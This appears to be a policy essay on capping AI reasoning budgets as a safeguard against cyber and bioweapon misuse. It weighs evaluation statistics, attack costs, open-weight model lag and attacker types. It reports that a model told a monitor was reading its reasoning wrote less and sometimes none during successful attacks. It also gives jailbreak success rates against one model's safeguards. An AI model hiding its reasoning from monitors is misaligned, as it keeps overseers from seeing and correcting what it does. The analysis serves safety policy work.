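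highest plausible success rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

Ten failures in ten attempts are still compatible with a true success rate as high as 26%. Lowering that upper limit to 1% takes about 300 failures in a row. Runs in AISI's cyber tests with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average, so 300 would cost about $3,000, which is very little for a large developer. A few successes in ten runs also leave a wide range of possible rates. According to OpenAI's card, GPT-5.5 completed AISI's simulated network attack in one of ten attempts before release, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

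A low score under the cap must also reflect the model's inability rather than its refusals. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test of 60 multiple-choice questions about practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Astra scored 63%, well below the expert baseline of 80%. But it had refused many of the questions, and when OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, the score rose to 90%. An attacker who got around the refusals could expect a score between 63% and 90%. For its most sensitive biology tests, OpenAI also uses a version of the model trained not to refuse, and an operator relying on a cap should test such a version too.

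### A margin for better tools

OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound, because longer runs, better prompts or different software might get more out of the model. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) supports this caution by arguing that a model's performance depends heavily on the software around it, and that the developer may not find the best software before release. Once somebody has found it, others can copy it freely.

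An operator can express its margin as a ratio:

margin = lowest budget at which the model succeeds ÷ cap

If the model first succeeds at 40 million tokens and the cap is 10 million, the margin is a factor of 4. Software that cut the tokens needed to a third would reduce it to 1.3. No one has established how large the margin should be. Some of the gains that Goemans and colleagues describe come from using more compute, which a cap on the total would limit. Efficiency gains are the greater danger, because they let an attacker do more within the same cap.

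A single new model can use up the whole margin. Irregular found that the average cost per success on its long cyber tasks fell by a factor of 2.7 from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. Later, OpenAI tested models on working out how programs function without their source code. It found that Astra solved 99% of the challenges within four attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 69% and used about four times as many output tokens.

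Astra also earned full marks on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws in a browser component into working attacks, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. OpenAI warns that Astra may have learned about some of these flaws in training, and the test includes a description of each flaw and its fix. The result is therefore weak evidence of an ability to find new flaws. But restricting customers to that effort level would not have reduced Astra's performance on this test.

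Astra also depends less on written reasoning, which weakens any cap on reasoning tokens. AISI estimated that Astra, without writing out any reasoning, can solve half of the competition mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figure was 3.6 minutes. AISI cautioned that Astra's training data may have included some of the problems, which would inflate its result. Even so, an operator that applied Sol's reasoning cap to Astra without retesting would have no good reason to expect the same protection.

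### How OpenAI has tested its high-compute versions

For some of its models, OpenAI sells a Pro version, which is the same underlying model in a setting that uses parallel compute. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) called the safety results of the standard reasoning version "strong proxies" for those of Pro, and OpenAI didn't repeat those tests on Pro.

OpenAI made an exception for biology and tested Pro as well. It thought the standard version was close to its High threshold, the point at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and parallel compute can raise scores further. It applied the High safeguards to the model in both the standard and Pro settings. OpenAI also ran its dangerous-capability tests at a higher verbosity (the setting for how much the model writes) than customers could select. Testing above the customer's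 limit is the right practice for a reasoning budget too.

Testing Pro only near a threshold makes sense if the developer knows roughly how much parallel compute adds. The GPT-5.5 results suggest it can add a lot. On a set of biochemistry tests, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 31.0%, GPT-5.5 scored 32.3% and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 39.3%. The gain from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.5 Pro was about five times the gain from GPT-5.4 Thinking to GPT-5.5.

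GPT-5.5 Pro also scored 81.67% on the test of practical biological knowledge, where standard GPT-5.5 fell below the 80% expert baseline. The test has 60 questions, so Pro beat the baseline by only one, and the result means little by itself. It did not change the safeguards either, because OpenAI was already treating GPT-5.5 as High in biology. But a developer that used the baseline as a strict limit for release would have reached opposite decisions about the two versions.

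In cybersecurity tests, OpenAI has given its standard models large budgets. GPT-5.5 worked for days on widely used, well-protected software without producing a complete working attack. OpenAI took this as evidence that the model was below its Critical threshold. Less than five months later, OpenAI's experts tested Astra at the Ultra effort level, with up to 64 subagents (agents working on parts of the task). After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a copy of a browser that lacked some of the usual protections. Adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours. OpenAI classified Astra as Critical and released it with stronger refusals, monitors, account enforcement and verified access.

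### The complaint about GPT-5.4 Pro

OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March 2026. Pro was available to developers and to customers on the Pro and Enterprise plans, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.4 doubles down on safety as competition heats up*. That month, Mahajan and a co-author (2026), in *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, complained that the system card covered only the Thinking version. They found no public safety tests of Pro, which they thought was probably the best model in the world for many tasks relevant to catastrophic risk.

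They found the problem by accident. While evaluating another model, they spent $6,000 running a biology benchmark on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of GPT-5.2 Thinking and noticed unexpectedly high scores. When they looked for official results to compare, they found that GPT-5.2 Pro had no system card either.

After readers responded, Mahajan and the co-author corrected the post, accepting that Pro was probably the same model with extra software around it and that OpenAI had explained its approach in the GPT-5 card. They had said from the start that GPT-5.4 Pro was very unlikely to pose a catastrophic risk, largely because of safeguards such as OpenAI's classifiers. They maintained a narrower complaint, which seems right, that outsiders couldn't tell whether GPT-5.4 was close enough to a threshold for Pro to need its own tests, or whether OpenAI had run such tests privately.

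OpenAI stated its general position in the GPT-5.5 card, seven weeks after the GPT-5.4 release, though not as a reply to the complaint. It treats the standard version's results as strong proxies for Pro's, but evaluates Pro separately when it judges that the setting could materially change the risks or the safeguards needed. Readers still have to trust OpenAI's judgement about when a separate test is necessary.

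One reader suggested a rationale for relying on the standard version. A customer can approximate Pro by asking the standard model the same question many times and having a model choose the best answer, so if the standard model is safe when used this way, Pro should be safe too. The argument works only if the developer has tested the standard model this way. It also implies that withholding only Pro would keep little capability from customers.

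After the earlier release of o3-pro, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, had asked only that companies say so when they skip a full assessment because they expect similar results. The issue is likely to come up again, since The Next Web (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to offer paying customers a Pro version of Astra.

### Declared budgets and legal thresholds

Lawmakers have tended to identify the most capable models by their training compute. Caparelli Piochi notes that the EU AI Act places models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations in its systemic-risk tier, and that a US executive order, since revoked, required reports above 10²⁶. DeepSeek-R1 used about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a third of the EU threshold, yet matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1. These thresholds determine which models receive extra scrutiny, but they don't specify how much inference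 compute a developer should use in its tests.

Caparelli Piochi proposes adding three requirements to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as technical annexes. Developers would declare the largest reasoning budget a customer can set for each call, and support this with signed technical specifications and logs that auditors can check. They would test dangerous capabilities at several budgets, up to the highest one available to customers. In high-risk applications, they would also keep full records of the model's reasoning and show them to auditors on request. He argues that none of these requirements depends on a research breakthrough.

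Testing at several budgets would be especially useful for a release that relies on a cap, because a small error in enforcement matters a great deal if success is rising steeply around the cap. The declaration is less useful because it covers only one call, and Caparelli Piochi notes that agents can make hundreds. Developers should probably also declare the largest total for a task and for an account.

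Logs of reasoning help only if the reasoning reflects what the model is doing, which Caparelli Piochi acknowledges is an open research problem. In tests, OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a decoy system and told it that a monitor was reading its reasoning. Astra then wrote much less reasoning, and some of its successful attacks contained none. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions caught every attack, so auditors would also need records of actions and total compute.

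He also says the declaration works only where the provider controls the hardware. For open-weight models, he would require developers to disclose the information in the model's documentation, which would inform users without restraining them. The proposals don't cover distillation, in which a small model trained on a stronger one's outputs may acquire the dangerous ability without needing a large inference budget. For that case, he suggests a separate requirement to disclose where a model's training came from.

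Goemans and colleagues note that the EU code already provides for monitoring after release. This matters for a cap because customers may find better tools after the developer has finished testing.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, defines its thresholds by what a model can do. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human intervention. The definition doesn't mention a token budget, so on a plain reading, a model that can do this only with 50 million tokens is still Critical even if OpenAI limits customers to 10 million. The cap would be one of the safeguards on that model. The framework also requires safeguards when OpenAI uses such a model internally, and a cap on customers wouldn't stop a rogue employee or a thief.

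### Systems built from many calls

Goemans and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, doubt that a developer can establish safety by testing a model before release, because others will combine it with tools, private data and models that the developer never tried. They suggest asking what someone with given resources could get the model to do in a given time. They also suggest that companies require an extra review before deploying a model with extended reasoning.

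A cumulative cap suits this approach because it fixes one of the attacker's resources. Attackers may still differ in others, such as stolen passwords, expert colleagues or an uncapped open-weight model for the easier work. OpenAI accounts for some of this for Astra by assessing whole operations, including those that combine permitted steps across sessions, accounts and products. A business may also build a security agent much more capable than the model alone, in which case Goemans and colleagues think the business should do some of the testing.

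The main objection is that the underlying model still determines most of what such a system can do. Google's Big Sleep, an agent that found a previously unknown software flaw, and many other prominent examples used models at or near the frontier. Goemans and colleagues accept this and want tests of models to continue alongside other measures. But they argue that as widely available models improve, more people can achieve dangerous results with them, even if the most capable systems still need the best models. A test under a cap is therefore worth doing, but it doesn't establish what people can build with the model.

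### When a cap counts as evidence

A cap on reasoning counts as evidence for a release decision when it changes the result of a realistic test, in which the model has good tools and doesn't refuse. The model must fail in every one of a large number of runs at the highest total reasoning a customer can use, and begin to succeed only well above that total. The operator must also enforce the cap on its own servers and across each customer's accounts. The operator can then claim that one customer is unlikely to complete the tested attack using this service alone. The claim doesn't cover untested attacks or people who can obtain more accounts.

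A limit on reasoning is only a product setting if the customer can change it, if it applies to each call but the number of calls is unlimited, or if nobody has measured its effect on the dangerous task. An operator that discovers a dangerous ability after release might reasonably impose an untested cap for a few days while it runs the tests, but it needs the results if it wants to keep the model available after that.

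## What the control is worth against different attackers

The value of a reasoning cap is the harm it prevents beyond what other safeguards prevent, minus the burden it places on legitimate users. In cybersecurity, that value probably lasts months, not years, because open-weight models soon gain the abilities the cap withholds. The cap is most effective against attackers who give up easily or have no other model to use, and it does little against a state.

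### An expression for the worth of a cap

An operator can estimate the worth of a cap over a year as:

worth = *N* × Δ*p* × *H* × (1 − *s*) − *C*

*N* is the number of serious attempts at misuse that get past the other safeguards. Δ*p* is how much the cap lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds, after the attacker has repeated or split the task as often as they are willing to. *H* is the average harm from a successful attempt, *s* is the share of attackers who switch to another route that works just as well, and *C* is the burden on legitimate users.

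Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 attempts a year get through and each success does $2 million of harm. The cap lowers the chance of success from 30% to 17.5%, as the 10-million-token cap did in the earlier hypothetical, and it costs legitimate users $3 million. If nobody switched, the cap would prevent $10 million of harm (40 × 0.125 × $2 million).

| | Few substitutes | Easy substitutes |
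|---|---|---|
| Share of attackers who switch | 10% | 80% |
| Harm prevented | $9 million | $2 million |
| Cost to legitimate users | $3 million | $3 million |
| Worth of the cap | $6 million | −$1 million |

The cap breaks even when 70% of attackers switch. An operator who tested only the model would see the same drop in success in both columns, so they couldn't tell which one applied. The expression works better for frequent, moderate harm, such as ransomware, than for a rare catastrophe, where the result depends almost entirely on the value chosen for *H*.

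### What attacks cost

Computation is too cheap to make attackers limit themselves, so a cap adds a constraint that price does not. AISI's runs of up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Runs on Irregular's most difficult challenges cost close to $100 each.

Harder targets cost more to attack, but still not much. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes a simulated company network with stronger defences than AISI's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models took control of it in every run they completed, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the median run with GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. The median run with GPT-6 Astra cost $429.

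Writing a new exploit can cost more than breaking into a practice network. Early in 2026, Anthropic spent about $4,000 on several hundred attempts to turn browser flaws into exploits with Claude Opus 4.6. Two attempts worked, which comes to about $2,000 per success, and only in a test environment without some of a modern browser's protections. In October, *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) put the cost of a working Firefox exploit at roughly $1,000. The researchers used the open-weight model GLM-5.3 and started from security fixes that the developers had published but not yet shipped to users. The two tasks differ too much for the costs to show a trend.

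These prices weaken the argument that a terrorist group couldn't afford to get much out of a stolen model. The computation for a single attack now costs less than a laptop. Price matters more in a mass campaign. Attacking 10,000 companies at $168 each would cost about $1.7 million, but a criminal who expected to earn more would still pay.

A real attack would also involve costs that the price of a run leaves out, and tokens may be the cheapest part. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, and its simulated network had no security staff. A configuration error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI's reminder that a real attacker would first have to get into the network, then avoid its defenders or act faster than they do.

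### Delay, effort and exposure

An attacker can get past a price on reasoning by paying it, but the operator won't lift a cap for money, so the attacker has to wait, do extra work or risk being noticed.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on the simulated network used 73.1 million tokens and took 15.4 hours. With a cap of 5 million tokens a day for each customer, it would take 15 days. A daily cap doesn't prevent the attack, but the delay may make it fail, because in that time the target might fix the flaw the attack depends on or replace a stolen password.

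An attacker who won't wait could open 15 accounts and pass findings from one to the next. That takes planning, and each account gives the operator another chance to notice. If the operator has a 10% chance of detecting any one account, and the chances are independent, then:

chance of detecting at least one account = 1 − 0.9¹⁵ = 79%

The 10% figure is invented, and the calculation assumes that false identities are hard to obtain. But the example shows how a cap might make an attack fail without raising the price of tokens, even if the attacker could easily afford them.

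### How soon a substitute arrives

The largest threat to a cap's worth comes from open-weight models, which have no cap.

Estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones vary with the kind of task. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that the gap had averaged four months since January 2026 on a general capability index kept by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. *How far behind are open models?* argues that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. More recently, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days open-weight models took to reach a score that a closed model had already achieved. In early December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

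In cybersecurity the gap seems somewhat longer. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports July 2026 tests in which GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months before them. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. In December, the deputy technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), quoted by Help Net Security, cited a lag of four to six months and said he expected open models to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027.

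Open-weight models can trail closed ones by more on the hardest tasks than they do on average. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable in cybersecurity than the strongest closed American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports a joint test by CAISI and AISI in which Kimi K3, then the best open-weight model, failed at the hardest levels of exploit development. But the gap can close quickly. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 was strong at building complete exploits without human help. That was about five months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model that could do this. The researchers work at Anthropic, which sells a competing closed model, so they have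 an interest in stressing the danger.

If an open-weight model will match the uncapped closed model in six months, the cap has six months to prevent harm. After that, an attacker loses little by switching to the open-weight model, while engineers who stay with the capped service are still restricted. In the invented example, the cap is worth $3 million over the first half-year, when only 10% of attackers switch. After that, it loses $1 million a year if 80% switch. An operator should review a cap whenever a strong open-weight model appears, and may have to remove it.

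The gap also limits how much a tight cap can achieve from the first day. AISI's time horizons, described earlier, roughly indicate where tightening stops helping. Cutting the budget from 50 million tokens to 2.5 million shortened the horizon about sevenfold, or 2.8 halvings. AISI's growth figures imply that the horizon at the larger budget was doubling about every 2.9 months before Mythos Preview. So the cap sets a model back to roughly where the best uncapped models were about eight months earlier (2.8 × 2.9).

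If a cap sets a closed model back by about eight months, an uncapped open-weight model that trails the closed model by six months is already ahead of the capped version. An attacker would do better to download the open model, and tightening the cap would burden only the people who kept using the closed one. The eight-month estimate depends on an extrapolated figure and a trend that newer models have broken, so it could easily be five months or twelve. Whatever the exact figure, a cap withholds from an attacker who can switch at most the difference between the closed model and the best substitute.

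### Why a substitute may not be as good

An attacker who downloads a large open-weight model still has to run it, which takes more memory than most home computers have. The attacker can rent the hardware or use a company that hosts the model, but that company can also keep records and close accounts. Hardware becomes less of an obstacle over time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the best models from a year or less before.

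Reliability may be the larger difference. On AISI's 32-step simulated attack, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't at the frontier when it came out. AISI didn't make the special effort that a determined attacker would to get the best performance out of the open models.

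A later test suggests a smaller difference. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian account of a report in Wired, describes two simulated break-ins set up by the evaluation company Vals. A version of GPT-6 Sol that OpenAI offers only to approved users met about 81% of the objectives, and an open-weight DeepSeek model met 73%. In the harder scenario, which required moving from one company's network into another's, the OpenAI model scored 27 out of 31 and the DeepSeek model scored 21. A DeepSeek run cost $2 to $3, and an OpenAI run cost $17 to $46. For an attacker who can try many targets, the lower price could make up for the lower success rate.

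The expression for a cap's worth can take account of a weaker substitute. If *p* is the chance of success with the full closed model and *q* is the chance with the substitute, then:

harm prevented = *N* × *H* × [(1 − *s*) × Δ*p* + *s* × (*p* − *q*)]

In the invented example, the full model succeeds 30% of the time. Suppose 80% of attackers switch to a substitute that succeeds 25% of the time. The cap then prevents 40 × $2 million × (0.2 × 0.125 + 0.8 × 0.05), or $5.2 million of harm, and is worth $2.2 million after costs. It was worth −$1 million when the substitute was as good as the full model, so a gap of five percentage points changes whether the operator should keep the cap.

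### Four kinds of attacker

An impulsive novice acts on a grudge or out of curiosity and may lose interest within hours. A cap that interrupts the model partway through a task could stop this person, who is unlikely to rent hardware or split the task to get around the cap. But refusals stop many of the same people, and a novice who gives up after one evening was probably not going to do great harm.

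A persistent novice has little skill but has time to wait out a daily allowance, ask for help on forums and learn to run an open-weight model. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, discussed below, defines a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. That sum would cover almost 180 of GPT-6.2 Astra's median runs on the simulated network, at $168 each, so the operator's cap on reasoning limits this person more than money does. The cap mainly stretches the attempt over weeks, which gives the operator more time to detect it and the novice more time to give up.

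A funded criminal group can buy stolen accounts, hire specialists and compare models. It will probably use an open-weight model for most of the work and a closed one only where the difference is worth the money. This prediction is based on prices and availability, not on observations of how such groups behave.

A state can run models on its own chips, train its own or try to steal the closed model's parameters, so limiting customers' tokens hardly affects what it can do. Even so, capable attackers sometimes use closed services. The operators of the espionage campaign that Anthropic described in November 2025 used Claude. Others already use open models. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that researchers at the company Dream found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

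It would be natural to conclude that a cap is a measure against novices. Invented numbers show why that may be wrong.

| Attacker | Attempts a year | Fall in success | Share who switch | Harm per success | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impulsive novice | 200 | 2 points | 10% | $100,000 | $360,000 |
| Persistent novice | 40 | 5 points | 50% | $1 million | $1 million |
| Criminal group | 20 | 10 points | 90% | $10 million | $2 million |
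| State | 5 | 10 points | 98% | $50 million | $500,000 |

Here the cap prevents the most harm from criminal groups because each of their successes does so much damage, even though nine in ten groups switch tools. If the remaining tenth also switched, the cap would lose more than half of its total benefit. An operator therefore needs to know how the most harmful attackers choose their tools, which is harder to learn than how often a model succeeds in a test.

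### How much help there was to withhold in biology

In biology, a cap can prevent only as much harm as the model would have added. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) measured that addition in a laboratory study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet and 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks, participants in both groups worked alone on five tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off.

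The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks. Four people with models did (5.2%), compared with five without them (6.6%), so the trial found no benefit on this measure. But so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a benefit. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

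Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they hadn't planned in advance. They estimated that using a language model multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.42, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. At 1.42, taking the language model away completely would lower success by 0.42 ÷ 1.42, or about 30%. At the top of the range, the reduction would be about 62%. A cap would have reduced success by less, because it takes away only part of the help.

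Among participants with models, those who used more tokens per session were not clearly more likely to succeed at growing cells. The estimate was imprecise, and participants chose how much to use, so those who were struggling may have asked more. Participants with models averaged 23 prompts a day, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. In the cloning task, the models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. The obstacles for these participants were a lack of practical skill and bad answers, and neither suggests that they most needed a large reasoning budget.

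But the trial took place in summer 2025, and a cap in late 2026 would apply to much stronger models. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models exceed its expert baseline on open-ended chemistry and biology questions by up to 60% and are increasingly able to give live help in the laboratory. Anthropic's pre-release tests of Fable 5 also suggested that the model could significantly help a malicious user. The trial's estimate is therefore a poor guide to how much help current models add. Researchers could measure what a cap withholds by giving one group of novices a capped model and another group the same model without the cap.

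A cap on reasoning that lowers an attacker's chance of success by only a tenth of a percentage point could still be worthwhile if one success would do enormous harm. In that case, though, refusing the request would usually be better than capping the reasoning.

### From effort to risk

The trial measured how much help a model gives without restrictions. To judge a safeguard, an operator must also estimate how many attackers will persist when it obstructs them. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out a method for doing this. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risk is below a stated level. The paper's example concerns a hypothetical developer whose model could help a novice cause large-scale harm.

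The developer first pays a team of testers to get harmful requests past the safeguards and records how long it takes them. It then estimates risk as:

risk = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the damage from a success, *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after *t* days of work, and *f*(*t*) describes how long attackers are willing to continue. The integral averages the chance of success over attackers with different amounts of patience.

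Safeguards slow attackers down. Without them, an attacker who sends *Q* requests a day needs *r* ÷ *Q* days to send *r* requests. If evading the safeguards takes another *E* days, the attacker needs *r* ÷ *Q* + *E* days to reach the same chance of success, and some attackers will have given up by then. To find the risk its model adds, the developer subtracts the risk that would exist without the model.

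A cap fits this scheme because it also delays attackers, who have to wait for the allowance to reset, plan how to split the task, or open more accounts. As an example with invented numbers, suppose there are ten attempts a year, each success does $100 million of damage, an attacker who finishes the work has a 6% chance of succeeding, and the risk without the model is $2 million a year. For simplicity, suppose also that nobody succeeds without finishing the work.

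| Safeguards | Days needed | Attackers who persist | Yearly risk | Risk added by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 40% | $24 million | $22 million |
| Cap alone | 60 | 15% | $9 million | $7 million |
| Refusals and monitors | 90 | 5% | $3 million | $1 million |
| Refusals, monitors and cap | 120 | 4% | $2.4 million | $0.4 million |

The cap adds 30 days whether it is used alone or with good refusals and monitors. It prevents $15 million of expected damage a year when used alone, but only $0.6 million when added to those defenses, because they leave few attackers to discourage. An operator who has those defenses but tests the cap alone would overstate its worth by a factor of 25.

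As open-weight models improve, attackers can do more harm without the developer's model, so that model adds less to the risk. Capping its reasoning budget then prevents less harm, because attackers could do more of the same harm with open-weight models.

Some of Clymer and colleagues' assumptions don't hold for a cap on reasoning. They assume that safeguards affect only time, but a cap also makes answers worse. They also assume that a novice sends a fixed number of requests a day and gains little from sending more, but repeated attempts are one of the main ways to get around a cap. Testers would need permission to repeat and split requests, use several accounts and get help from an open-weight model. The method already includes a suitable measure of quality, because the developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as useful as the unrestricted model's answer).

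The method also assumes that the developer has time to react. Clymer and colleagues allow one month to repair failing safeguards. In one of their simulations, risk took three months to pass the acceptable level after somebody found a way round all the safeguards at once. They say that their argument doesn't cover harm that takes only a few requests or a few days, and Astra's run took only 15 hours. The daily cap described earlier would stretch that run to 15 days, but a developer that needs a month to respond would still be too late.

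### Compared with refusals, fallback and verified access

Safeguards fail in different ways, so a cap may catch some of what the others miss.

| Safeguard | What the operator must recognise | What someone who gets past it receives | Main cost to defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | A harmful request | Full help | No help with work that looks harmful |
| Fallback | A risky request | The stronger model | A weaker model for flagged work |
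| Verified access | Who the user is | The abilities of an approved user | Exclusion of people who can't qualify |
| Cumulative cap on everyone | All the use by one person | More computation | Long tasks stop early |

A cap on everyone is the only one of the four that doesn't require the operator to judge a request's purpose or a user's credentials. That makes it most useful against a long attack made of innocent-looking requests, which refusals and fallback tend to miss. A cap that applies only to flagged requests loses this advantage.

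Refusals prevent more harm than a cap when they work, but they seem to work much better on some models than others. In Fasano and colleagues' simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time and never succeeded against Claude models with safeguards on. If the Claude results hold up outside Anthropic's own tests, few attackers get far enough with Claude for a cap to matter. Many would with GLM-5.3, but anyone can run that model without a cap, as is often the case for models with weak safeguards.

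Verified access can give defenders a head start that a cap on everyone can't. Anthropic first released Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, which, according to Fasano and colleagues, used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before attackers had similar models. A social-media post reproduced by Mediafax describes a paper that tried to measure the benefit. It found that the 13 large American firms with early access disclosed about 120% more flaws than a comparison with 267 Chinese technology firms would predict. The gain was about 40% when the comparison was with 26 large firms outside China. Both figures are weak evidence, because Anthropic chose the 13 firms and more disclosures don't necessarily mean safer software. But a cap that stopped these firms' longest searches would have reduced any benefit.

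### What defenders lose

A cap can end a defender's test too early. A company that wanted to know whether GPT-6.2 Astra could take over its network would have to let the model try, and a cap of 20 million tokens would stop it just over a quarter of the way through the median run on AISI's simulated network. Delay also hurts defenders, whom the NCSC advises to patch flaws within hours. A daily allowance that held up an intruder for two weeks would hold up the company's own test for just as long.

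Defenders may still need less computation than attackers for some of their work. In Anthropic's browser tests, finding a flaw cost about a tenth as much as turning it into an exploit. A cap between those two amounts would let an engineer find and repair the flaw but make it harder for an attacker to exploit it. That is the best case for a cap that applies to both attackers and defenders. The difference may not last, since Anthropic measured it with Opus 4.6 and later models write exploits much more easily. Defenders also sometimes need exploits to show which of many flaws are urgent. And they have to search all of their software for flaws, while an attacker needs to find only one they can exploit.

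A cap on reasoning does the most harm when defenders are already short of time. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) describes a wave of critical flaws disclosed in October 2026 and cites reports that the people who respond to attacks were under strain. A cap in such a month could leave known flaws open for longer, and *C* should include the harm from those flaws as well as the users' inconvenience.

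Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the cap stops 100 defenders from finishing a test, and each loses a 2% chance of preventing a $2 million break-in. That adds $4 million to the cap's cost, so its worth in the earlier example with few substitutes falls from $6 million to $2 million. Verified access could recover most of that loss by exempting defenders who qualify.
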